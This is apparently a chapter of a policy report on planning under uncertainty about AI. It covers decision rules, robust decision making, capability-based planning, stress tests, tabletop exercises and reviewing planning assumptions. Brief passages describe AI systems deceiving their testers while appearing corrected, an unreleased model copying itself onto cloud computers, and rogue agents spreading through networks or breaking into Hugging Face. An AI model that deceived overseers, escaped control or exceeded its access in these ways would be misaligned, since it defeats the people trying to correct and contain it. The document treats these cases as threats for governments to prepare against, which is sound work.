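Once a government has made its assumptions about capability and deployment, it has to choose a strategy, and the best strategy in one scenario may be a poor one in another. Suppose it is preparing for AI-assisted attacks on public services. It can wait and see, build shared capacity (a modest team of investigators and testers that every department can call on), or start an emergency build, hiring hundreds of specialists and replacing vulnerable systems at once. The table gives invented losses, in billions of pounds, for scenarios in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off. Each loss is the net cost of the strategy plus the damage from attacks.

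| | Slow | Continued | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Build shared capacity | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Emergency build | 8 | 7 | 9 |

The emergency build loses slightly less if progress continues than if it slows, because the government gets more use out of what it bought. Each strategy is best in only one scenario, so the government needs a rule for choosing between them.

### Three rules and three answers

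A government that wants the smallest worst loss compares only the highest figure in each row. These are £20 billion for waiting, £12 billion for shared capacity and £9 billion for the emergency build, so it chooses the emergency build. In his 2020 article *Maximin*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that this rule is generally a bad way to regulate, because avoiding the worst case can cost more than it is worth. He thinks it can make sense when the worst case is catastrophic and nobody can put a probability on it, though less so if avoiding it is very expensive. Here the emergency build saves £3 billion in take-off compared with shared capacity, but costs £6 billion more if progress slows.

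The rule's result also depends heavily on which scenarios the planners include. If they had left out take-off, the worst losses would be 6, 3 and 8, and the rule would favour shared capacity. If they had added a catastrophe in which every strategy loses £100 billion, the rule would rank all the strategies equally.

Regret is the difference between what a strategy loses in a scenario and what the best strategy for that scenario would have lost. In take-off the best possible loss is 9, so a government that waited and lost 20 has a regret of 11. The largest regret is 11 for waiting, 3 for shared capacity and 8 for the emergency build, so a government that wants to minimize its largest regret builds shared capacity. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this rule in 1951 because he thought looking only at the worst loss was far too pessimistic. A catastrophe that no strategy can reduce adds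 no regret to any of them, so it doesn't affect the choice.

A weakness of the regret rule is that adding an option nobody wants can change which option it selects. Suppose someone proposes disconnecting public services from the internet, with losses of 15, 12 and 1. No rule would select this proposal, but it lowers the best possible loss in take-off from 9 to 1. The largest regret for shared capacity then rises from 3 to 11, while the largest for the emergency build stays at 8, so the government would now choose the emergency build. An official who wanted the emergency build could therefore get it by adding a proposal she knew would be rejected.

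If the government is willing to assign probabilities to the scenarios, it can choose the strategy with the lowest expected loss. Savage argued that a consistent person should decide in roughly this way, using her own probabilities if she has nothing better. With an 80 percent chance of slow progress, 15 percent of continued progress and 5 percent of take-off, waiting has the lowest expected loss.

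| | Worst loss | Largest regret | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 20 | 11 | 1.90 |
| Build shared capacity | 12 | 3 | 2.65 |
| Emergency build | 9 | 8 | 7.90 |

Three reasonable rules give three different answers from the same nine figures, so two officials can agree about what AI might do and still disagree about the budget. It may help them to work out how much the probabilities would have to change to alter the decision. If the chance of continued progress stays at 15 percent, shared capacity has the lowest expected loss when the chance of take-off is between 12.5 percent and about 63 percent. Waiting is better below that range, and the emergency build is better above it. An official who puts the chance of take-off at 20 percent and one who puts it at 50 percent should therefore both vote for shared capacity.

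### Amending a strategy until it holds

All these rules are ways to choose from a fixed list of strategies. In robust decision making, the method that Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed at RAND, analysts also improve the strategies. When they find a scenario in which a strategy fails, they amend the strategy and test it again. They stop when the government can accept the remaining failures or when fixing them would cost too much.

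Suppose the government decides that it cannot accept a loss above £10 billion in any scenario. It starts with shared capacity, which exceeds that limit in take-off, with a loss of £12 billion. The analysts find that the team is too small and that hiring takes a year. They add standby contracts with security firms and get parliament to approve emergency spending in advance, so that the team can grow tenfold within a month. If this costs £1 billion and cuts the loss in take-off to £10 billion, the amended strategy's losses in the three scenarios are £3 billion, £4 billion and £10 billion. It stays within the limit in all three, and costs £5 billion less than the emergency build if progress slows.

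Next, the analysts look for ways the amended strategy could fail. Other governments may call the same security firms in the same week, so the analysts add a reserve of former staff who do not work for contractors. The attack may also come from a model that its developer has been using internally for months, in which case the public indicators would give no warning. To cover this, the analysts add a request that developers notify the government of internal use. Each amendment takes money or effort, and the analysts will eventually reach one that isn't worth making.

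The amended strategy is not the best in any of the three scenarios, and its expected loss is 3.5 at the probabilities above, compared with 1.9 for waiting. A finance ministry that trusted those probabilities could reasonably object to paying the difference. The limit of £10 billion is also a political choice. The original strategy would have passed at a limit of £12 billion, and none of the strategies would have passed at £8 billion.

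Lempert and his colleagues use a computer to identify the conditions that a plan's failures have in common. People planning for AI have to do this by hand, so they will find only the failures they can imagine. Even so, asking what would make a plan fail usually produces more useful answers than asking which future is most likely.

### Policies for any timeline and for one

Sarma and colleagues sort AI policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Some are worth having whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from a kind of AI very different from today's. For a government, these include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking trends in capability, and forums for working with other countries. For an AI developer, they include safety research, and for a research funder, better ways of measuring what AI can do. These institutions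 and skills can be adapted to different kinds of AI. For example, people who know how to test one kind of system can learn to test another.

Other policies make sense on only one timeline. Imposing strict safety requirements in the next year or two assumes that dangerous systems will arrive soon. Waiting to see how jobs are affected before retraining workers assumes that such systems will not arrive soon, or at least that workers will lose their jobs gradually. Sarma and colleagues do not reject such policies, but they want governments to state what each policy depends on and to reconsider the policy as evidence comes in.

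The sorting rests on argument, since nobody ran the policies through a set of scenarios. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND report, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) The argument is convincing about what to build but less convincing about timing. A testing institute that takes four years to set up is useful if powerful AI arrives in 2035 but not if it arrives in 2028, so its value also depends on the timeline. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues want governments to start immediately with whatever they can finish quickly. A government might lend 20 experienced civil servants to a temporary testing team this year while it recruits for the permanent institute.

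International forums also may not belong on the list, because global cooperation is at its lowest score in two of the five British scenarios, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. A forum that relied on goodwill between the United States and China would do little in either scenario, though a forum of close allies might survive.

### A pilot of capability-based planning

"Technical expertise" is too general to put in a budget. Defence and homeland security planners get more specific lists from capability-based planning, which identifies what an organisation must be able to do across many scenarios rather than preparing mainly for the most likely one. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pilot of this method for AI in the summer of 2026.

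One example is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible, whom it should consult, and what law would let it make the cloud company shut the computers down. If nobody can answer one of these questions, the government has found a gap in its preparations.

Mengesha and colleagues chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class they picked three yes-or-no axes and looked for a scenario to fit every combination. For cyberattacks, the axes were whether anyone intended the harm, whether only a few actors had the capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. For loss of control, they were whether only a few actors had the capability, whether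 the harm was tangible, and whether AI had improved itself. Three axes give eight scenarios per class and 32 in all, though the paper also gives totals of 28 and 29.

One method starts with a list of 65 government capabilities, each defined as an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores, on three-point scales, how much the capability would help and how much harm using it would do. Separate scores matter because an action such as shutting down a large cloud provider might be both very effective and very damaging.

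The team then counted the share of scenarios in which each capability met a given rule.

| Rule | The capability counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No regret | helps at least partly, without severe harm |
| Decisive only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe harm |
| Do no harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
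| Worst case | meets the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens human existence |

Most of the rules ranked the capabilities in a similar order, and nearly all put mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. The exception was the decisive-only rule. Containing AI systems already in use ranked first under that rule, meeting it in 32 percent of scenarios, while mobilising institutions met it in only 4 percent. This means a government would need coordination in almost every crisis but could seldom rely on it to end the crisis.

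Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this pattern holds up, a government could act before it has settled how much risk it will accept. That would be very useful, but the pilot is much too small to support it. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a panel of experts. The other 52 capabilities could easily change the order. With 28 or 29 scenarios, 4 percent is a single scenario, so one changed score would double the figure or reduce it to zero. Only seven scenarios counted towards the worst-case rule. The team says it does not hold the results strongly and calls the numbers illustrative.

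The rules also overlap enough that they would tend to agree for reasons unrelated to AI. Four of the five require a capability to help at least partly. Every case that meets the do-no-harm rule also meets the no-regret rule, and every case that meets the worst-case rule also meets the load-bearing one. The decisive-only rule sets a higher bar for effectiveness, and it is the one that disagrees. The pilot also gives each scenario equal weight under every rule except the worst-case one, so it never compares the worst loss, the largest regret and the expected loss, which led to three different answers above.

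The scenarios are not neutral either. When several fitted the same combination, the team kept the more severe one. It checked the scenarios against the five British futures and found that each could happen in at least two, but only about 14 percent fitted Slow Burn. Without weights, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, the mix of scenarios determines how much each kind of future counts. A government that thought slow progress was likely would be planning from a set in which most scenarios involve faster progress.

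The pilot's other findings are tentative for the same reasons, but they give officials something specific to check. The raters thought a government would have to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. Loss of control looked hardest to improvise for. In some of those scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities would each be essential to the response, so a government with six of them might be hardly better off than one with none. Existing institutions could handle more of the response to biological attacks and cyberattacks. Measures to contain computing power, models, systems in use and infrastructure were needed only in existential scenarios.

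The recommendations are stronger than the rankings because they are inexpensive and would be sensible anyway. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and to check that it has working contacts with developers, suppliers and allied regulators. Britain already has a process for this. It assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026, but has no agreed set of AI crises to assess them against. Rating all 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios would take 1,820 sets of judgments per round, so the main requirement is experts' time. A government would still have to audit its existing capabilities afterward, because the ratings would only show which ones it needs.

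### Three exercises for one policy

Most departments start with a proposed policy and want to know whether it will work in different scenarios. The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises for testing this. As an example policy, the British government might propose that AI developers let its testers examine every leading model for 30 days before release.

Backcasting means describing a future the government wants and working back to the present. Suppose the British government wants to reach 2030 without any dangerous AI capability becoming public before defenders are ready for it. By 2029, somebody must have the power to delay a release, which requires a law by 2028 and a draft bill in 2027. Officials sort the steps into those that Britain controls, such as the bill, and those it can only influence, such as whether an American company cooperates. Backcasting is good at exposing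 deadlines but less good at showing whether the plan would work, because participants start by assuming that it did.

The second exercise considers shocks, which the Government Office for Science divides into policies that fail, trends that stop and unexpected events. Two of its examples apply here. Testers might find that they cannot evaluate a very general system for all its possible uses, in which case 30 days of testing would give false reassurance. The large companies might also lose their lead to a developer that has signed no agreement. Shocks can also be favourable. If every country adopted the same safety standards, Britain could share the testing and would waste money by doing it alone.

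To stress-test a policy, officials run it through all five scenarios and ask what would help or hinder it, whom it would hurt and what they should change today. The table applies these questions to the 30-day test.

| Scenario | What happens to the policy | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | It works, but testers find few new dangers | Start with a small team |
| Open Frontier | Freely available models nearly match the best, and some developers never submit theirs | Test models after publication too, and warn defenders |
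| Augmented Growth | It works well, because countries share standards | Divide the testing with allies |
| Transformation Economy | A few foreign companies control the best systems, and Britain may lose access | Make testing a condition of government contracts |
| Take-Off | The dangerous model is in use long before its public release, and it deceives its testers | Test during development and monitor internal use |

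The policy works in two of the five scenarios and fails in the other three for different reasons. In Take-Off, the United States gives close allies limited access several months before the public, so British testers would have plenty of time and the 30 days would not be the problem. The policy fails because by then the leading system already controls critical infrastructure and hides its aims well enough that attempts to correct it seem to succeed.

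Testers who can examine a model at any stage, whoever built it, would help in both Open Frontier and Take-Off. Since the government would need testers in every scenario, it can start training them for this now. The contract condition helps mainly in Transformation Economy, and only if the companies want British contracts enough to accept it, so officials could draft the clause and keep it in reserve.

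Officials also have to consider how people would react to the policy. A developer might release its models elsewhere first and leave British hospitals without the newest tools for a month. A complete stress test would include these reactions in every row.

### Describing a future in which the policy works

In a stress test, officials look for futures in which a policy fails. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes the converse: a policy's proponents should write down a plausible future in which it makes the world better, working out step by step what happens next. If they can't, the policy probably has a serious flaw. Passing this test is only a minimum standard, so a policy that passes may still be a bad idea.

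For example, suppose a company submits its new model for the 30-day test in March 2028, and on day 12 the testers find that it can break into a records system used by most hospitals. The agreement is voluntary and a rival is due to release a similar model the following week, so the company has a strong incentive to go ahead. To prevent harm, either somebody must be able to order both companies to delay, or the hospitals must be able to repair their systems in the remaining 18 days. The original proposal included neither a legal power to order a delay nor a repair team, so it needs one of them.

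The AI Futures Project recommends checking whether everyone in a scenario is acting in their own interest, given what the others are doing. Each country that signs an international agreement to slow AI development, for example, will look for ways to cheat, even if the agreement looks stable. The group found this problem in its own work while writing a scenario in which the United States and China agreed to pause development. It realised that the two countries would have no reliable way to check on each other, because much of the technology for doing so did not exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the scenario to develop that technology, which also changed its view of what governments should do first.

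Other policies fail because they solve a different problem. The AI Futures Project gives the example of making AI companies legally liable for harm. Liability may deter a careless product launch, but it will have little influence on an American company that is two months ahead of a Chinese one and suspects that its best internal system is out of control. The group accepts that someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI could write a good scenario in which liability helps. The two sides would then at least know that they disagree about the danger rather than the law.

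A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that leaders such as Donald Trump often act on impulse rather than in their country's interests. A reply conceded that they may, but still considered it a weakness if a plan worked only when a major actor behaved that way. Anyone proposing such a plan could answer this criticism by explaining why the actor probably would. This seems right, and it puts the burden of proof on those whose plan depends on the unlikely behaviour.

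A more serious problem is that a detailed scenario seems more likely than it is, because each added detail makes it easier to imagine but less probable. Its writers may end up defending an unlikely future. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and suggests writing several scenarios with different starting points. Scrutiny works best alongside a stress test, since writers who have had to describe both success and failure are less likely to believe either story too readily.

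The group has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out a way to delay superintelligence. In Lawfare's podcast interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, the interviewer asks Kokotajlo why he had already changed his estimate of how likely governments were to adopt the plan. A plan can fail at adoption even if everything after that makes sense.

### What tabletop exercises add

In the table of losses at the start, the government chooses a strategy and then one of three scenarios occurs. In a real crisis, officials may have to act before they know which scenario they are in. Tabletop exercises, in which people play officials responding to an invented crisis, are a good way to see how much this matters.

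RAND runs a series of games called Infinite Potential. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one game, each lasting two hours with 11 to 14 players. The players act as the senior committee of the US National Security Council. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's computer systems.

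The players wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China was behind the attack, but they needed China's help at once to lock down networks if an AI system was acting on its own. Preparing for both possibilities would be extremely difficult, so quick identification of an attacker was one of the capabilities they most wanted. They also looked for measures that would be right whoever was to blame, such as isolating possibly compromised data centres and strengthening the defences of essential services.

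The games also exposed more ordinary gaps. The players wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines but did not know which those were, who could switch them off, or whether the government could coordinate the shutdown with the companies that owned them. A planner filling in a table of losses could easily write "shut down infected systems" without discovering these gaps.

RAND later combined the results of 26 games it ran between June 2025 and February 2026. The games used five scenarios, including a surprise cyberattack and a crisis over energy on the Korean Peninsula, and in each one AI had outpaced the government's ability to control it. The researchers collected the issues, capabilities and response plans players thought they would need. RAND's Rich Girven describes the team's aim as "not prediction but preparedness". By the time of a post by Girven, the team had run 52 games with nine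 scenarios.

Some difficulties recur across quite different crises. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China exploits American anger about AI and job losses before attacking AI infrastructure. Here too, the players struggled to identify the perpetrator in time to respond. They also found that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication from federal agencies. Investing in attribution would therefore better prepare a government for both a rogue AI system and a foreign campaign, which makes it a reasonable candidate for a robust strategy.

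The games cannot show how likely any of these crises is, since the researchers wrote them, or whether the capabilities the players asked for would have worked. Players who ask for a way to analyse a hostile AI system within hours have identified a need, but perhaps one that nobody can meet. Smith and colleagues leave judgments about the best policies to later work with more runs. More runs would help to separate common reactions from one group's quirks, but players would still be reacting to crises that RAND had designed.

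The choice of players also matters. About two-thirds of the 50 people in the robot games were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and nine of the 12 in one game were junior analysts. Analysts may be more or less willing than a real cabinet to shut down a power grid. Only one game had players who were all current or former officials.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on a longer record from a different exercise, 43 games of Intelligence Rising played over four years. In these games, the facilitators saw races between AI developers make the world less stable, and they concluded that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. These conclusions are plausible, but the game's designers decided which actors could race and what cooperation would achieve. If the rules reward cooperation, players will find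 that it works however many games are run.

A tabletop exercise is most reliable as a test of whether people know what to do, because the players' confusion is real even in a simulated crisis. AI companies could run such tests at little expense. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI did not at first connect with its own agents, would make a good subject. A company could tell its security staff that another firm has reported an intrusion, give them two hours, and see whether anybody checks the company's own agents, who has the authority to stop them, and whether that person can be reached.

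## Labelling, reviewing and dropping an assumption

Once officials choose a strategy, other people have to work from its assumptions, often years later and without having heard the original discussion. They may mistake a severe scenario for a forecast, or keep using a figure long after it stopped being true.

### Labels that people misread

British health officials learned from the 2009 influenza pandemic that calling their planning figures a "reasonable worst case" had led many readers to take them for the likely outcome. The Department of Health explained in its 2011 strategy that nobody had told readers how unlikely a worse outcome was. The strategy described planning assumptions as "not a prediction", but it kept the word "reasonable" and still gave no probability of a worse outcome.

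Climate scientists had a similar problem with RCP8.5, a greenhouse gas emissions pathway published in 2011. In it, global carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. According to Carbon Brief's *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, its creators placed it at the 90th percentile of the available scenarios without climate policy, and wrote that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any of the pathways. It became known as "business as usual" as it passed from the energy modellers who built it to the climate scientists who used it. In *Emissions*, a comment in Nature, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked people to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome.

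Some scientists defended the pathway. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) reported that total emissions so far were within 1 percent of the pathway's, and that it was also the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters answered that the pathway's overestimate of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels cancelled out its underestimate from land-use change. In *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* (2020), Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy maintained that RCP8.5 was "neither problematic nor misleading".

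The two sides were partly answering different questions. A pathway can match total emissions until 2050 and still be a poor guide to 2100, so an engineer might reasonably use RCP8.5 for a road that should last 25 years but not for a sea wall that should last 80. The engineer could not tell from the phrase "business as usual" which period the pathway was suited to.

Others worried about how people would use the criticism. Mann (2020) pointed out in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* that a newspaper column dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts relied heavily on an earlier article by Hausfather. A reply on RealClimate, a climate science blog, accepted dropping the phrase "business as usual" but called the change "just not very substantive".

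The wrong label did have lasting substantive effects, however. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, expect about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 in a new medium scenario in line with current policies. Compared with that scenario, warming is about 0.7°C higher in the average scenario without climate policy and 1.7°C higher in RCP8.5. Anyone who thinks the world was heading for RCP8.5 therefore overestimates by about 1°C how much climate policy and cheap clean energy have reduced expected warming.

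The label also made the pathway harder to drop. In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, which set out the scenarios for the next round of climate research and left out emissions as high as RCP8.5's. They considered such emissions no longer plausible because renewable energy had become cheaper, governments had adopted climate policies and recent emissions had been lower. President Trump posted that a United Nations committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

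Planners should drop an assumption when the evidence no longer supports it. Dropping the pathway looked like an admission of error because so many people had presented it as a forecast. The change was also only partly good news about the climate. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7* notes that even the lowest new scenario no longer stays below 1.5°C of warming, and that warming could still exceed 4°C in the highest.

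The third case is *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. Many readers took the title as a prediction for that year. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their median dates for artificial general intelligence when the scenario was published as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Kokotajlo has explained that 2027 was his median when the group began writing. By publication it was only his mode, the single most likely year, but changing the dates would have taken a lot of work.

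The mode and the median can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5 percent chance that a system arrives before 2027, 18 percent that it arrives in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029, and less for each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and the forecaster gives an 82 percent chance that the system will not arrive in 2027.

When the group published new forecasts around the end of 2025, several newspapers compared the old mode with new medians, or with the output of a model that used median inputs. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved back about two and a half years, to December 2030. Measuring from the old mode of 2027 makes the delay look like about three and a half years.

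The newspapers were not entirely to blame, since the AI Futures Project admits that it did not report its old medians very prominently. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the group tried to depict what it thought most likely on the main points, and that "we could debate" whether this means the median or the mode. A planner needs to know which it is, because the percentile rule cannot start from a mode.

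### Whether disclaimers help

RCP8.5 and *AI 2027* both came with warnings to readers. The AI Futures Project says it stressed its uncertainty several times in the original scenario, and it has since added a paragraph about this to the foreword. These cases show that a disclaimer can fail, but they don't show how often, because nobody counts the readers who understood it.

An organisation could test its disclaimer by giving a severe scenario to two groups of staff, one with the words "this is not a prediction" and one without, and asking both how likely the scenario is. If the answers are about the same, the disclaimer isn't working. A third group could receive the scenario with a probability of exceedance or, as in the CDC's Covid-19 scenarios, with the planners' best estimate beside it.

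The third version would probably work best. Someone who reads that 840,000 deaths is "not a prediction" still has to guess how likely that many deaths are, and may well guess badly. Planners who have no probability they trust can at least say that they are not giving one, and explain why.

### Finding the assumptions in a plan

Better labels only help with assumptions that someone has written down. Researchers at RAND developed a method for finding unwritten assumptions while helping the US Army with long-range planning. The Army had been extrapolating from trends, which became much less useful when the Soviet empire collapsed. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) start with an existing plan and ask what must be true for it to work.

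Suppose a health department plans to protect hospitals from AI-assisted attacks by hiring 30 investigators, who will use the best available AI system to analyse break-ins. The department has written down how capable it expects the attackers' systems to be. It may not have noticed that it also assumes an American company will keep selling it access to the system its investigators will use. That assumption is important by Dewar and colleagues' test, because the department would have to change its plan significantly if the assumption were false.

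The planners then ask which important assumptions could plausibly fail during the period the plan covers. For example, the American government might restrict foreign access to the best models, or the company might withdraw the system after an accident.

Next, the planners choose a warning sign for each vulnerable assumption. Dewar and colleagues call this a signpost, and it serves the same purpose as a trigger. It should be unambiguous and impossible to fake, which rules out some popular measures of AI. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard, and that this version differed substantially from the one Meta released. A department that used the leaderboard as its warning sign would have been reacting to a model that the public could not get.

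Finally, the planners look for actions that protect the assumption and actions that prepare for its failure. Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the difference with an unreliable car. Taking the car to a garage makes a breakdown less likely, while joining an auto club helps the driver if it breaks down anyway. The health department could sign a five-year contract for access to the American system and keep a freely available model running on its own computers in case the contract fails.

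Planners usually find it harder to think of ways to prepare for an assumption's failure, because they have to plan again as though it had already failed. Dewar and colleagues suggest inventing a plausible world in which it has. The resulting scenarios are sure to be relevant to the plan, unlike many that outside consultants write. But they start from the plan's own assumptions, so they can miss a danger the plan doesn't cover. A British planner who had used this method on the influenza plan might have questioned the death rate without thinking of a coronavirus.

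The method's developers admit that the evidence for it is thin, because nobody can count the surprises it has prevented. Dewar offers examples from his own work instead. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had done much about it. In 1987 the team found that a proposed military doctrine assumed the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The planners changed the doctrine to address this, but the United States kept its lead, so events never tested the change. These examples show that the method can find hidden assumptions, but not that organisations that use it do better.

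### A sample entry

The health department should record each important assumption so that someone who was not involved in making it can use it. The entry below is invented, but its figures follow from the time-horizon projections discussed earlier. Those projections start at 12 hours in February 2026 and double every four months, reaching about 540 hours in December 2027.

| | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | By December 2027, criminals will have AI systems that succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 540 hours, or about three months |
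| Use | A level to plan for, not the department's forecast |
| Probability of exceedance | None given, because experts disagree about the doubling time. Published rates give between 130 and 2,200 hours |
| Owner | The department's head of cybersecurity, who can change the figure and order interim measures |
| Date | Set on 1 December 2026. Expires on 1 June 2027 unless the owner renews it |
| Dependent decisions | How many investigators to hire, which hospital systems to take off the internet, and how many days each hospital must be able to run on paper |
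| Review triggers | An independent test puts any system above 200 hours before June 2027, or AI agents break into a hospital network with nobody directing them |
| Action to protect the assumption | Ask developers to give advanced help with hacking only to users they have checked |
| Action in case it fails | Prepare to disconnect patient records within an hour, and sign standby contracts with security firms |

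A reader who thinks 540 hours is absurdly high can see that the department is not predicting it, and can also see who to complain to and which decisions a lower figure would affect. The department did not give a probability that the real figure will exceed 540 hours, because it had no good basis for one. The range of 130 to 2,200 hours shows how widely the published rates vary. It does not allow for the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic, so the real figure could be higher still.

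The trigger of 200 hours is slightly above where the assumed rate would put the best systems in June 2027, so a system that passed it before then would suggest that the department had planned for too slow a rate. But testers may struggle to measure such long horizons, so the entry has a second trigger that does not depend on a test. A fuller entry would also have a trigger for slow progress. If no system had passed 70 hours by June 2027, roughly the level implied by the slowest published rate, the department could consider hiring fewer investigators.

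### Expiry dates

The April 2026 RAND report by Sarma and colleagues shows why an entry needs a date. Under "Current Status", a table of indicators describes the best models as "well below expert level" on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. But an earlier chapter reports that, as of 20 February, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored roughly 85 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 roughly 70 percent. Human test-takers averaged 60 percent. Experts may do better than the average person, but it is hard to see how 85 percent could be well below expert level.

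Somebody probably drafted the table before the February scores came out, and nobody updated it. The scores in the chapter are dated, so readers know to look for newer ones, but the entry in the table is not. An official who copied it into a plan would have started with an assumption that was already out of date.

Other entries in the table were out of date within a few months. One describes models as well below experts on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier and the organisation behind the test declared that tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). On security, Sarma and colleagues wrote that models had limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own, but in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

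Planners can work out roughly how long a statement about current AI capability will remain useful. If the time horizon doubles every D months, then after T months a figure that was right when somebody wrote it down will be too low by a factor of 2^(T/D). If the decisions that depend on it would still be sound with an error of up to a factor of K, it should expire after

T = D × log₂(K)

With a doubling time of four months, an assumption about AI capability that can be off by a factor of three lasts a little over six months. At METR's faster rate of 89 days, it lasts less than five months. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the world in the late 2020s. Assumptions about deployment can usually last longer. The share of American firms using AI rose by only four percentage points in eight months, so an assumption about it might need checking once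 a year.

An expiry date should force the owner to check the assumption, but not necessarily to change the plan. If the department revised its hospital contracts every six months, it would never finish the work. The owner only has to ask whether new evidence would change any of the decisions that depend on the assumption. If not, she can renew the entry in an afternoon. Until she renews it, nobody should be able to sign a new contract that relies on it.

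Dewar also recommends reviewing assumptions even when a plan is working, because over time an organisation can absorb them into its routines until people forget they are assumptions, or accept them so completely that nobody can challenge them. If the assumptions of Britain's 2011 influenza strategy had needed renewing every two years, several officials would have had a reason to ask why it contained nothing on suppressing an epidemic.

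### Automatic triggers or scheduled judgement

Reviewing an assumption may not lead anyone to act, so some AI developers have adopted if-then commitments. As Mengesha and colleagues describe them, a developer defines in advance a dangerous capability (the "if") and the safeguards or other measures it will adopt when a model has that capability (the "then"). The developer does not have to predict when a model will reach that point.

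The main advantage is that people choose the response before they are under pressure. A company that has spent a billion dollars on a model and is about to release it will find many reasons to think the model is safe. Governments can have the same difficulty. In February 2020, British ministers had alarming figures about Covid-19 but no agreed point at which they had to act.

Sarma and colleagues recommend clear triggers for reassessing a plan but are wary of "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. They point out that AI has passed professional exams, reached top scores on tests meant to last for years, and gained users very quickly, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They think this is partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue at the time about what they mean, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody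 can fully foresee.

The missed milestones are weaker evidence against if-then commitments than they seem. Sarma and colleagues mention no government that had promised to act when a model passed a bar exam, and if nobody had agreed on a response, the lack of one is not surprising.

Disputes about thresholds are a more serious problem. Sarma and colleagues suggest, as one trigger, that planners should revise any assumption that powerful AI is a long way off once AI substantially automates more than 50 percent of AI research. By Anthropic's figures, Claude wrote over 80 percent of the company's new code but led only 26 percent of its research and development. One planner could conclude that Anthropic had passed the threshold months ago, and another that it was only about halfway there. Mengesha and colleagues add that developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and that outsiders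 can't reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

People also change their minds about where a threshold should be. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that he had lowered his estimate of the time horizon AI would need, at an 80 percent success rate, before a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones. He cut it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Forecasters should revise their estimates when the evidence changes, but a company that could move its own safety threshold as easily would not be bound by it.

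Scheduled reviews avoid this argument because nobody can dispute that the date has arrived, but they are easy to postpone. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues tentatively planned to update their forecasts every quarter. Lifland and colleagues published the second-quarter update in August, partly because the group had been busy finishing *AI 2040*. In November, by contrast, the group published a new forecast five days after METR's report on Anthropic. A late forecast does little harm, but a security agency may be too busy to review its assumptions because those assumptions have failed.

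### The evidence from 2026

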